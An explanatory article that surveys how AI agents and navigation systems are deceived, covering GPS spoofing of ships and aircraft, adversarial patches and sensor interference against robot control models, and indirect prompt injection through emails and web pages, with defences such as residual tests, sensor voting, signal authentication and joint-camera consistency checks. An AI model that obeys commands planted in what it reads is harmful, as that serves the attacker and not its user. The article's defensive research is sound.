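# Deceiving an AI agent's sensors and deceiving its reasoning

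## What it means to deceive an agent's sensors or its reasoning

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a task from a person and works through it in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Some agents run machines, such as delivery robots, drones, cars and robot arms. Others are purely software, and they search, read files, run code and send messages. Both kinds depend on information from outside, so somebody may be able to misuse an agent by controlling some of the information it receives, without breaking into it.

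An attacker can deceive an agent by making its observations false, so that it reasons well from false information, or by leaving the observations true and getting the agent to draw the wrong conclusion from them. The kind of defence that could have helped depends largely on which of the two happened, and researchers disagree on how to distinguish them.

### The agent as a loop

A delivery robot carrying a parcel to an office building observes through a camera, a satellite receiver and sensors on its wheels. It infers where it is and what is ahead, rolls forward a metre, and observes again from the new position. A software agent asked to pay the month's invoices works in a similar loop. It searches the user's mailbox, reads the results, infers which invoices are due, then opens a supplier's record and reads that. An input channel is any route by which information reaches an agent, so the camera,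 the receiver and the mailbox search are all input channels.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences for robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, write the loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m is memory and retrieved material, and o is the raw observation at step t. The agent uses these to build a structured picture of the world, s (for example, the door is twelve metres ahead and the path is clear). It then produces internal reasoning h, a plan p and an action a. The action changes the robot's state, r, and its physical surroundings, x, and the next observation comes from the changed surroundings.

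Some robots don't separate these stages. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements, and its representation of the world, reasoning and plan may never take a form that anyone can inspect.

The chain also applies to software if x stands for the mailbox and the payment system. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, credits an early framework called ReAct with the blueprint for such agents, a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The review rightly lists tool responses alongside sensor readings in its account of how an agent perceives. A tool result, meaning whatever a search, database, program or other tool returns to a software agent, is the invoice agent's observation because it is the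 agent's only view of the mailbox.

### Two definitions and a test

Sensor deception gives an agent a false observation of the world, either by forging a signal or by causing the agent to misread a genuine one. In spoofing, the attacker sends a sensor a counterfeit signal that the sensor registers as genuine. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern designed to make a vision model misread a scene.

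Reasoning deception leaves the observation correct, and leads the agent to give it the wrong authority or to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Sensor deception and reasoning deception differ in where the agent's processing first goes wrong. If a delivery robot goes to the wrong door because its satellite receiver reported a position forty metres off, the first error was in the observation. This is sensor deception, and every later step may have been faultless. It is reasoning deception if the receiver was accurate and the camera correctly read an unauthorised printed notice, but the robot then treated the notice as an order.

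The same test works when the invoice agent pays the wrong account. If the supplier database returned a false account number and the agent copied it, the agent made no error of logic. If the agent instead carried out a command that a stranger had planted in an email, it read the email accurately but mistook the command for an instruction from its user. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing a command in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction from its user or operator. A false tool result therefore resembles a spoofed sensor, and a planted command resembles a misleading argument, even when both arrive through the same search.

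Adversarial patches don't quite fit the test. A camera photographs a printed patch accurately, but the vision model then reports an object that isn't there or misses a real one. The model's interpretation of the signal therefore has to count as part of the observation. An investigator has little to check in a vision-language-action model, which may never report objects. Liu and colleagues list one attack in which a patch disrupts such a model's step-by-step reasoning, and they record it under both the sensor, as the entry point, and the reasoning, as the target.

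False web pages are also hard to classify, but it seems better to count them as false observations than as correct observations followed by bad inference, even when the search tool returns the page faithfully. The agent ran the search to learn a fact, not to learn what some page contained, and its logic may contain no error to fix. It lacks an independent check, such as a second source that the same attacker cannot forge by the same act. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) groups such cases with other corrupted tool content, calling them source errors that reach the agent as plausible results.

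The test does not depend on whether anyone intended the failure. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot can crash in exactly the same way whether it misses an obstacle by accident or because of an adversarial patch, and in both cases the observation failed first. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that analyse remote-sensing data, documents tools that gave wrong results without any attacker, even though they ran normally and reported no problem.

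### Four kinds of case

Crossing the two kinds of deception with the two kinds of agent gives four cells.

| | False observation (sensor deception) | Misled inference (reasoning deception) |
|---|---|---|
| **Embodied agent** | Forged satellite navigation signals at sea and in the air; patches and sensor interference against robot control models | Printed signs that a vehicle or drone obeys; a simulated lunar habitat with accurate sensors |
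| **Tool-using agent** | False results from searches, code and other tools | Commands planted in web pages, emails and files; a model that wrongly decided real people were simulated |

The habitat could arguably go in either row. Its agent is software, but it runs life-support equipment for a simulated crew of four, and its commands have physical effects inside the simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), the habitat is stable by default, so life support deteriorates only if the agent's commands cause it to. The case of the model and the real people concerns simulation awareness, which is a model's stated belief, right or wrong, that its surroundings or the people in them are simulated. It belongs under misled inference because the people were real and the model drew the wrong conclusion about them.

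What an attacker must control depends on whether the target is a robot or a software agent, and on whether the attack falsifies its observations or misleads its inferences. To falsify a robot's observation, the attacker must interfere with the physical signal or place something in view that the vision model will misread. The attack must still work as distance, angle, light and motion change, and Liu and colleagues find that real-world testing of such attacks remains weaker than digital testing. To mislead a robot's inference with a sign, the attacker only has to put readable content where the robot will pass. To falsify a software agent's observation, the attacker needs some control over the tool, the source behind it or the connection between them.

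Planting a command probably requires the least of an attacker, since anyone who can send an email can write something that an office agent may later read. Hossain and colleagues note that prompt injection works for attackers who can see only a system's inputs and outputs, while targeted corruption of the reasoning process often requires at least partial knowledge of the system's internals.

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For robots this figure depends heavily on where the experimenter stops counting. Liu and colleagues recommend two separate rates over the same N trials:

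- planning rate = (trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal) / N
- execution rate = (trials in which the final physical state meets it) / N

If a robot adopts the attacker's plan in 80 out of 100 trials but completes it in only 30, reporting only the 80% adoption rate would overstate the danger. The robot's success rate with no attack present is also needed, because otherwise an attack that simply ruined the robot's performance at everything could look precise.

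### Where researchers draw the line

Published surveys cut the subject up in other ways, and each way points towards a different place to put a defence.

Hossain and colleagues divide an agent into four layers: perception, "brain", action and interaction. They place prompt injection under perception because the attacker alters the input before reasoning starts. They place "manipulation of reasoning" under the brain layer, where small errors, each plausible alone, add up to a false conclusion. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also places indirect prompt injection at the perception boundary, but treats it as the start of an attack that then crosses layers. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of "agent traps", as Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) reproduces it, lists hidden commands under perception and biased framing under reasoning.

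If a planted command is a perception problem, the natural remedy is to filter text before the model reads it. Hossain and colleagues match input filtering to this layer, but they also report that filters work less well against attackers who adapt, for instance by spreading an instruction over several turns of a conversation.

The review classifies some attacks oddly. It lists poisoned web pages under both perception, as a form of indirect prompt injection, and interaction, but it lists the manipulation of a robot's sensors only under interaction. Its main finding, that 66% of the papers concern perception, depends partly on this scheme. Prompt injection features in 36 of the 85 papers, and a reviewer who classified it elsewhere could easily report a much lower share.

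Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first boundary it compromises, regardless of what happens afterwards. If the attacker corrupts the image, the light or another raw signal, the failure belongs to the sensor. If a camera correctly reads a planted sign and the robot obeys it, the failure is one of "semantic authority", because the robot treated part of its surroundings as a source of instructions. Corrupted signals call for more robust perception, while planted signs call for a record of where each piece of information came from and what it may change. A filter for malicious text does not solve the sign problem, because a sentence can be harmless and still lack the authority to override the user's goal.

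For signs and sensors, this rule gives the same answer as the search for the first departure from the truth, but for tools the two differ. Liu and colleagues group tool results, retrieved documents and memory as context, whether they contain a false fact or a planted command. Their rule finds where untrustworthy material enters, which is not always where the falsehood begins. The grouping is useful to an engineer up to a point. A record of sources helps stop an agent from following commands in a stranger's email, but it does much less to protect the agent from a wrong account number in a database it has good reason to consult.

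Even for planted commands, knowing the source is not always enough. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes prompt injection as a family of attacks whose properties depend on the injected text, the user's authorised task and the surrounding system. Restricting what untrusted sources can make an agent do does protect it, but this fails when the attacker is an insider or a source is mislabelled. In those cases, something still has to judge the content.

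In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey more than 500 papers and sort them by the agent capability involved. They put spoofing and patches under perception, faulty reasoning under cognition, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) under planning. They group defences the same way, and warn that a failure in perception spreads to every capability that depends on it.

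Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, doubt that looking for the faulty layer is enough. They model a robot as three optimisers in a row. Given an instruction x and an estimate ŝ of the robot's state:

- the language layer picks the goal g* that maximises U(g | x), its fit to the instruction
- the planner picks the path τ* that minimises a cost J(τ | g*, ŝ), such as time or energy
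- the controller picks the motor commands u* that minimise a tracking error K(u | τ*, ŝ)

A robot can hurt someone even when each layer does its own job perfectly, because physical risk rarely appears in any of the three layers' objectives and information is lost at each handover. For example, the controller receives a path without the reason for keeping clear of the table's edge. Asked to grasp a fragile glass quickly, a robot may choose the right goal and a sensible plan, then break the glass because the plan required more acceleration than the grip could handle. Someone looking for the first false step would find none. Ma and colleagues favour a set of safety conditions that hold across all layers, with shared assumptions and continuous feedback between them.

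This objection to neatly sorting robot failures is fair, but it is weaker against sorting deceptions, because much of the evidence for it concerns accidents and poor plans. When someone has forged a signal or planted a command, there is a first error to find, even if the damage comes from how the system's layers pass it along.

Most defences apply at the point where an agent's decisions become actions. Of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues collected, 46 cover this point, 20 cover sensors, and only 5 cover signs and other readable content in a scene. A guard on actions can stop a robot arm from swinging at a person, but it is poorly suited to detecting that a robot is driving to the wrong door while staying within every limit.

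### Why errors compound

A feedback loop normally reduces errors. If a robot drifts to the left, it observes the drift and steers back. A simple model is eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + d, where e is the robot's error, d is the new error added at each step and k is the fraction of the old error that remains after correction. If d is one centimetre and k is 0.9, the error levels off at ten centimetres. If k is 1.1, the error exceeds eleven metres after fifty steps. False observations can push k above one because the robot then bases its corrections on a wrong estimate of its position, and those corrections increase the error.

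Liu and colleagues describe how errors can build up in vision-language-action models. A disturbed image changes the start of a movement, the movement changes what the camera sees, and the model makes its next decision from a worse position. The size of the original disturbance is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that physical dynamics can enlarge an error before anything corrects it. Ma and colleagues add that robot software seldom passes its uncertainty from one module to the next, so the robot continues when it should slow down or look again.

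A wrong result can shape a software agent's next query, which determines what the agent reads next. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares one agent loop under faithful, misleading and withheld evidence. It attributes the main danger to misleading results that keep arriving and prevent the agent from recovering. If only an early result is false and later calls can return faithful evidence, the agent can still recover.

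## Forged satellite navigation signals at sea and in the air

The best field record of sensor deception comes from ships and aircraft that received forged satellite navigation signals. It covers thousands of vessels and flights in ordinary service. Ships continually broadcast the positions their receivers compute, so researchers can examine those positions afterward. The forged signals mostly deceived navigation systems and the crews who rely on them, not AI models. But a delivery robot may carry the same kind of receiver, and forged signals would give it a false position too.

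### Why a receiver accepts a counterfeit

A satellite receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from satellites whose orbits it knows. GPS, the American system, is the most familiar. For each satellite i the receiver obtains a distance

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's own clock. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The calculation contains no term for where a signal really came from. A set of forged signals that agree with one another has a perfectly good solution, which happens to be the wrong place.

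Forged signals can also easily override the real ones. In an article on attacks against shipping, Georgia Tech (2026) describes the real signals as extremely weak by the time they reach Earth. Civilian GPS signals also typically have no encryption or authentication, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary receiver therefore has little besides format and strength by which to judge a signal, and a forger can copy the format and transmit at a higher strength.

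Jamming is cruder than spoofing because it only drowns the real signals in noise. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), a presentation by the airlines' trade body IATA, notes that jamming is usually obvious because the receiver stops producing a position, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps producing one. According to a working paper from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, spoofing frequently affects flight safety more than jamming does.

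One false position can mislead several instruments at once. For aircraft, Faqir lists the terrain warnings, the position the aircraft broadcasts and any system that takes its time from the satellites. On a ship, the receiver feeds the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that sends the ship's identity, position and speed to everyone nearby. The false position then reaches other crews, even if their own receivers are working properly.

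### How much spoofing there is

Raymaker and colleagues examined AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for ships whose reported motion was physically implausible, and then for places where many ships showed such motion together. They flagged 2,663 ships and 17,936 episodes, totaling more than 31,000 hours. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Most of the flagged ships had only one episode, but about 8% had twenty or more.

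The episodes cluster in 31 zones, and the researchers find strong evidence of spoofing in 22. Outside reports support the finding in 13 of those 22, while the only evidence in the other nine is the pattern of movement. The evidence is only suggestive in the remaining nine of the 31 zones, which are mostly on inland rivers. The researchers graded the zones themselves and knew which zone they were grading, so the strong ratings based on movement alone deserve some caution.

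Their map of where spoofing happens is more reliable than their count of affected ships. All 31 zones remained when they varied their main distance threshold between 2 and 10 km, and in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of under 0.1% of vessels. But in the Gulf of Mexico, where ships' positions jumped in unison on 31 December 2024, they counted 13 affected vessels under a strict rule and 1,196 under a loose one. The event also appears in public American data, where the count varies similarly, from 10 to 634.

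Many of these ships were probably not the intended targets. Off Gaza, dozens of vessels reported positions at an airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Raymaker and colleagues suspect spillover from air defence. In the Black Sea, false circular tracks made a cruise ship's record almost unreadable. Position errors can also occur without an attacker. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour in January 2026 when at least seven ships near Long Beach showed position jumps, most likely because of an American GPS test.

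Some false positions come from the ship itself. Raymaker and colleagues identify between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that probably falsified their own AIS broadcasts. In such cases the ship's receiver can be accurate while its broadcast deceives distant regulators and trackers. They rely on the broadcast to observe the ship's position, so this is also sensor deception, but a better receiver on the ship would not prevent it.

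The aviation figures are harder to reconcile. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) reports about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, with 41,000 between 15 July and 15 August. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), citing the same working group, reports a rise from 300 incidents a day to more than 3,000 over the same months. CANSO's count includes jamming, which could explain its higher August figure, but then it is odd that both series start at 300.

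Figures attributed to ICAO often come from other organisations. For example, Faqir showed an ICAO regional meeting IATA's count of 36,253 interference reports from January 2023 to September 2024, of which 10,497 concerned spoofing. OPSGROUP's total for a single month is almost four times that spoofing figure, most likely because IATA counted reports while OPSGROUP counted affected flights, and many crews presumably never file a report. Both found a steep rise. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, summarises a later report to ICAO by six European states, which gives almost 123,000 flights affected by radio interference of all kinds.

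The newest official assessment, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), gives no overall count of incidents. This September report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. GAO's November summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, explains that the FAA can investigate incidents only after somebody reports them. FAA officials blamed their budget. GAO made nine recommendations, and until the FAA acts on the ones about monitoring, American figures will probably continue to depend on pilots' reports.

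### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025, the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship, was crossing the Red Sea from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. The day before, a British maritime warning office had announced that several vessels in the Red Sea were reporting GPS interference lasting hours.

According to Georgia Tech, the ship then appeared to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and head in a new direction. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS position was at one point about 80 km inland. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to Jeddah. Nobody was hurt, but the salvage took more than five weeks and the grounding cost millions of dollars.

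The evidence that the Antonia received forged signals is strong. Raymaker and colleagues found straight false tracks off Port Sudan from January 2025, nearly four months before the Antonia's. Their latitude matched that of the Antonia's false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. On 21 January the reported position of the bulk carrier Charmous jumped onto such a line. At least 11 other vessels within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times, which a faulty transponder on one ship could not cause.

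It is less certain that the forged signals caused the Antonia to run onto the shoal. Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that Windward, a ship-tracking firm, considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later the same outlet published *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025), but the confirmation came from another tracking firm's review of the same kind of data. Pole Star's analyst called the event "jamming" but described the use of counterfeit signals, which is spoofing.

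AIS records show what a ship transmitted, but not what the officers believed, what was on the radar or why nobody stopped the ship. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause, and the published case rests on tracking data, not on an official investigation. Spoofing is the probable cause of the grounding, and no other explanation has much support, but it remains an inference.

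It is also unclear how the deception caused harm. A jump of hundreds of miles is hard to believe, so the officers may well have realised that the position was wrong. They would then have needed a fallback, which is what an agent does once it has rejected an input. Georgia Tech researchers interviewed professional mariners and found that many ships carry no paper charts. One mariner told them, "If you don't have charts and you're being spoofed, you're a little screwed." They also found that crews rarely practise celestial navigation and that many ships have no clear procedure for a suspected cyberattack.

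### Checking the position against the ship's own motion

A crew or an onboard computer can check a satellite position against dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last trusted one using speed, heading and elapsed time. The speed and heading can come from instruments that a forged radio signal doesn't affect, which makes dead reckoning an independent check, at least for a while.

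Suppose the satellite position has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 m along one axis, and dead reckoning has one of 12 m. Suppose also that both errors follow the Gaussian bell curve and are independent of each other. The residual, d, is the difference between the two positions. Independent errors add by their squares, so the standard deviation of the residual is

σ = √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13 m

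A common rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds three standard deviations, here 39 m. Without spoofing, a Gaussian residual falls outside that range about 0.27% of the time. If the computer runs the test every second, that produces about ten false alarms an hour (3,600 × 0.0027 ≈ 9.7).

A higher threshold cuts the false alarms quickly, but the test then misses more.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms with an honest receiver | Chance that a single test catches a 50 m displacement |
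|---|---|---|
| 39 m (3σ) | about 10 an hour | 80% |
| 52 m (4σ) | one every 4 hours or so | 44% |
| 65 m (5σ) | one every 20 days or so | 12% |

How much this matters depends on how often spoofing happens. If a ship meets one episode in every 500 hours of sailing, the 39 m rule produces nearly 5,000 false alarms for each real episode, and any sensible crew will switch it off. The 65 m rule produces about one false alarm per episode. The assumed rate is too high for most ships, since Raymaker and colleagues flagged fewer than one vessel in a hundred over more than two months. Calibrated suspicion means doubting inputs as often and as strongly as the evidence of forgery warrants. A detector that ignores how rare forgery is will fail that standard however good its sensors are. How much burden a crew should accept for each extra check is a separate problem, which comes up again when an agent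 has to choose whether to trust, check, ignore or stop.

Requiring two consecutive breaches of the 39 m limit reduces false alarms with less of a drawback than raising the limit. False alarms fall to about one in 38 hours, and detection takes one more second. This estimate assumes that errors are independent from one second to the next, which real errors seldom are. A current that dead reckoning doesn't account for will push the residual in the same direction for minutes at a time, so false alarms tend to come in long runs, and requiring a second breach prevents fewer of them than the estimate suggests.

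Raymaker and colleagues used their own residual test. They predicted each ship's next position from its earlier track with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement, and flagged any report more than 5 km from the prediction. They also flagged speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. An episode began only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were anomalous, and it ended after 120 minutes without anomalies.

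The study's 5 km threshold is more than a hundred times the one in the worked example. The researchers avoided a limit of 1 or 2 km because reflections off the coast, timing faults and disturbances in the upper atmosphere can produce errors of hundreds of metres without any forgery, and a lower limit would have raised more false alarms without finding more spoofing. After they removed impossible speeds and positions on land, only 0.3% of residuals exceeded 5 km. The drawback is that the study misses smaller displacements, shorter episodes and interference with a single ship, so its totals are a lower bound. The threshold is suitable for mapping spoofing worldwide, but a ship near a reef needs a much lower one.

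Speed limits work better as a check when they fit the particular vessel. In the California event that Haley and Goward describe, a container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots, which the 60-knot rule would catch. A tanker's reported speed rose to just over 30 knots, which is implausible for a tanker but within a limit high enough for every vessel.

A residual test is weakest against slow change. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) cite demonstrations in which a ship gradually left its course without triggering an alarm, because the false drift resembled the effect of wind or current. Dead reckoning also becomes less accurate over time. If its error grows from 12 m to 60 m, the three-sigma alarm threshold rises from 39 m to about 180 m. Correcting dead reckoning with the satellite receiver's position reduces the error, but if that position is already false, the correction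 copies it into the estimate used to check the receiver.

### Voting among sensors

An agent with three or more sources can take a majority vote. If f sources may be false, 2f + 1 interchangeable sources are enough, because the remaining f + 1 are true and form a majority. Three sources are enough to handle one false source, and five are enough to handle two.

Interchangeable sources must measure the same thing about equally well, and they must not all fail from one cause. Three satellite receivers on the same mast pick up the same counterfeit signal, so they all report the same wrong position. One forgery has produced three false readings, and the ship would need seven sources to outvote them under the formula. It is better to count sources by how many separate forgeries an attacker would have to make, so that the three receivers count as one. Three receivers, a radar fix on the coastline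 and a depth reading compared with the chart then amount to three sources. These are not very interchangeable, since the same depth occurs in many places and radar finds no coastline in mid-ocean.

Agreement between receivers can be a sign of forgery, because dozens of ships in different parts of the sea would not all report the same spot at an airport if their signals were genuine. Raymaker and colleagues found that, within a typical zone, 72% of the flagged vessels followed the same pattern of displacement, although they were registered in some 30 states.

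A ship therefore needs a different kind of navigation source. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, notes that the British government wants international approval for ships to use eLoran, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. A forged satellite signal would not affect eLoran, although an attacker might still forge both. A robot arm already has two kinds of source, since it can compare its camera images with readings from its joint sensors.

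### Signing the signal

Authentication lets a receiver reject forged data before it computes a position. Europe's Galileo satellites offer this to civilian users as Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Each satellite sends its navigation message, which contains its orbit and clock data, with a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The system discloses the key a little later, and the receiver uses it to recompute the tag. If the two tags match, the message is genuine and unaltered.

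By the time a forger can read the key, it is useless, because the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the disclosure. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock of its own. It also has to be sure of the key. Galileo generates its keys in a chain, each one computed from the next by a function H that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse:

Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ)

The satellites disclose the chain in the opposite order, starting from K₀, which is digitally signed. A receiver checks each new key by applying H to it. If this leads back to a key the receiver already trusts, the new key is genuine. A forger who has every key disclosed so far still can't compute the next one.

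Authentication proves where the data came from, but not how far the signal travelled, which determines the calculated position. The signal covers about 300 m in a microsecond, so a genuine message that arrives a microsecond late gives a distance about 300 m too long. If somebody rebroadcasts real signals, the authentication tags can still be valid while the position is false. Authentication makes it much harder to invent a satellite message, but the receiver still needs other checks on arrival times and on the resulting position.

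The protection from a signed satellite signal also ends at the receiver. The sanctioned tanker Hyperion appeared in AIS records at false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual, and Raymaker and colleagues conclude that the ship itself falsified the data. A signed satellite signal would not have helped regulators reading those records, because the ship's AIS broadcast was unsigned. GAO found a similar gap in the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, where weak authentication could let an outsider send a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance.

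A receiver that rejects every forged signal can still be left without a position if the forgeries drown out the real signals. In 2022, interference that GAO attributes to spoofing disrupted satellite navigation around Dallas airport. Pilots turned to ground-based navigation and radar guidance, and the disruption delayed more than 230 departures. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that crews in the strait have periodically had to steer by eye since at least June 2025.

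## Patches and sensor interference against robot control models

A robot arm that follows spoken instructions depends on its cameras and microphone. Interference corrupts the signals these sensors record, while an adversarial patch makes the vision model misinterpret an accurate camera image.

A defence can usually recover more from a patch than from interference that wipes out part of an image. No later processing can bring back an object that the camera never recorded. A patch usually covers a small area and leaves the rest of the image accurate, so a defence that locates the patch can ignore it and use the rest. A pattern of light projected into the scene falls between the two, because the camera accurately records a scene that the attacker has altered.

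Most of the experiments use robot arms that pick up and move small objects, in simulation or on a real table. Many use OpenVLA or π0, two openly available vision-language-action models. The usual simulated benchmark, LIBERO, has four task suites, which test spatial layouts, different objects, different goals within one scene, and longer sequences of steps.

### How patches reached robots

By 2014 researchers were studying adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a vision model give a wrong answer. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, trace the printable patch to a 2017 paper by Brown and colleagues. By 2018 other groups had made physical patterns that kept working as the viewpoint changed. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, tested patches on robot control models. Patches made with full access to OpenVLA raised its failure rate from 40.8%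 to 100%, while patches made without that access left it at around 40%. This suggested that keeping a model's internals secret was good protection. However, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, later produced patches that required no prior knowledge of the model's architecture. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found that a patch made for one set of tasks often disrupts others. They warn that private models may inherit the weakness from the public models their developers built them on.

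### Interference with cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight physical sensor attacks from the security literature, six on cameras and two on microphones. The camera attacks either blinded the camera or altered its image by blurring it, scrambling it, or adding stripes or false content. One microphone attack drowned out the user's spoken instruction, and the other added a false one. A false spoken instruction counts as sensor deception because the user never said it.

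The researchers simulated the effects of these attacks, using three strengths for each camera attack. They tested four models (OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and a variant called π0-fast) on all four LIBERO suites, then repeated the attacks on a real robot arm.

OpenVLA was by far the most fragile model. Averaged over the suites, its success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.7% under camera attacks of medium strength, while π0's fell only from 94.2% to 89.5%. Lu and colleagues attribute the sturdier models' robustness to their use of several camera views. Even so, the strongest blinding attack cut π0's success rate to 53% and OpenVLA's to zero.

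For three of the four models, the most damaging attack in simulation came through the microphone. π0 succeeded in only 18% of trials when it received no instruction, worse than under any camera attack. The comparison is a little unfair, since the simulated microphone attack removed the instruction entirely while most camera attacks left part of the image usable. Losing the instruction mattered most where the scene gave no hint of the task. In the suite that sets different goals in one scene, no model succeeded in more than about 10% of trials without an instruction.

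The false voice command reduced OpenVLA-OFT to under 2% on average but left π0 at 78%. OpenVLA-OFT has a component that makes it follow instructions more closely, which Lu and colleagues think made it easier to hijack.

On the real arm, camera attacks reduced success more than microphone attacks did. Each of the four models tried to pick up and place a block ten times per condition. The models succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with no attack, 12 of 240 under the camera attacks and 31 of 80 under the microphone attacks. In failed trials, the arm dropped objects, hit things, grasped the wrong object or moved erratically.

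The simulated and physical results don't seem to agree as strongly as Lu and colleagues say. Under the strongest projected-light attack, π0 still succeeded in 91% of simulated trials, but in only one of ten on the real arm. That is a small sample, and the task and training data were different, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. Simulation appears to have understated the danger to the more robust models.

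Success rates can also hide how much physical harm a bad signal does. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied camera faults without an attacker, using π0.5 (a successor to π0) and another model, GR00T. When the camera on π0.5's wrist went black at the start of a task, the robot succeeded in 21.3% of trials and displaced other objects in 5.3%. When the same camera froze on its first image, the robot never succeeded and displaced other objects in 42.7% of trials. It also pressed on something with sustained high force in 36% of trials, compared with none when the camera went black. A frozen image misleads the robot in a way that a black one doesn't, because it looks normal but is out of date. The difference is similar to that between spoofing a satellite receiver with false signals and jamming it.

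### What training on corrupted images recovered

Lu and colleagues defended the models with adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with the correct actions as targets. They first trained each model on clean data, then continued with a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of the six camera attacks. The table gives average success over the four suites. The last two columns are also averaged over the six camera attacks at medium strength.

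| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

After the training, OpenVLA regained a little under half of the success rate it had lost to the attacks, but its success on clean tasks fell by about three points. Its recovery varied widely by attack. Success under blur rose from almost nothing to 44%, but success under the attack that scrambles parts of the image rose only from 4% to 16%. The training did not include microphone attacks, which had hurt three of the models most in simulation. The researchers also tested the models on the same six attacks they had used for training, so the table provides little evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar interference.

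### Checking the camera against the joints

A robot arm has sensors in its joints that measure its posture, a sense called proprioception. A printed patch can't alter those readings, so they provide an independent check on the camera. The five-step defence by Wang and colleagues from November 2026 compares where the arm should appear in the image with where the model's visual features place it.

1. The software takes the joint readings, the known shape of the arm and the known position of the camera, and calculates which parts of the image the wrist and gripper should occupy.
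2. The model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, divides the image into a grid and produces a list of features zₖ for each cell k. The software has already worked out from clean images what features are typical of the robot and of the background.
3. Each cell receives a robot-likeness score, Rₖ = D_B(zₖ) − D_R(zₖ). Here D_B is the squared distance of the cell's features from the typical background and D_R is their squared distance from the typical robot, both scaled by how much such features normally vary. A high score means that the cell resembles the robot.
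4. The software converts the scores into weights wₖ that add up to one, then computes the discrepancy D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²), where dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell that the arm should occupy.
5. If D exceeds a threshold, the software looks for the cells that contribute most to it, leaving out the area where the arm belongs. It hides those cells from the model one after another until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit on how much it may hide. The robot then acts on the rest of the image.

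Suppose 99% of the weight lies on the real arm and 1% lies ten cells away. D is then √(0.01 × 100) = 1. If a patch draws 60% of the weight to that spot, D rises to √(0.6 × 100), or about 7.7. Wang and colleagues found that some patches produce robot-like features where there is no robot, while others suppress the features of the real arm. Both effects move weight away from the arm's position as calculated from its joint readings.

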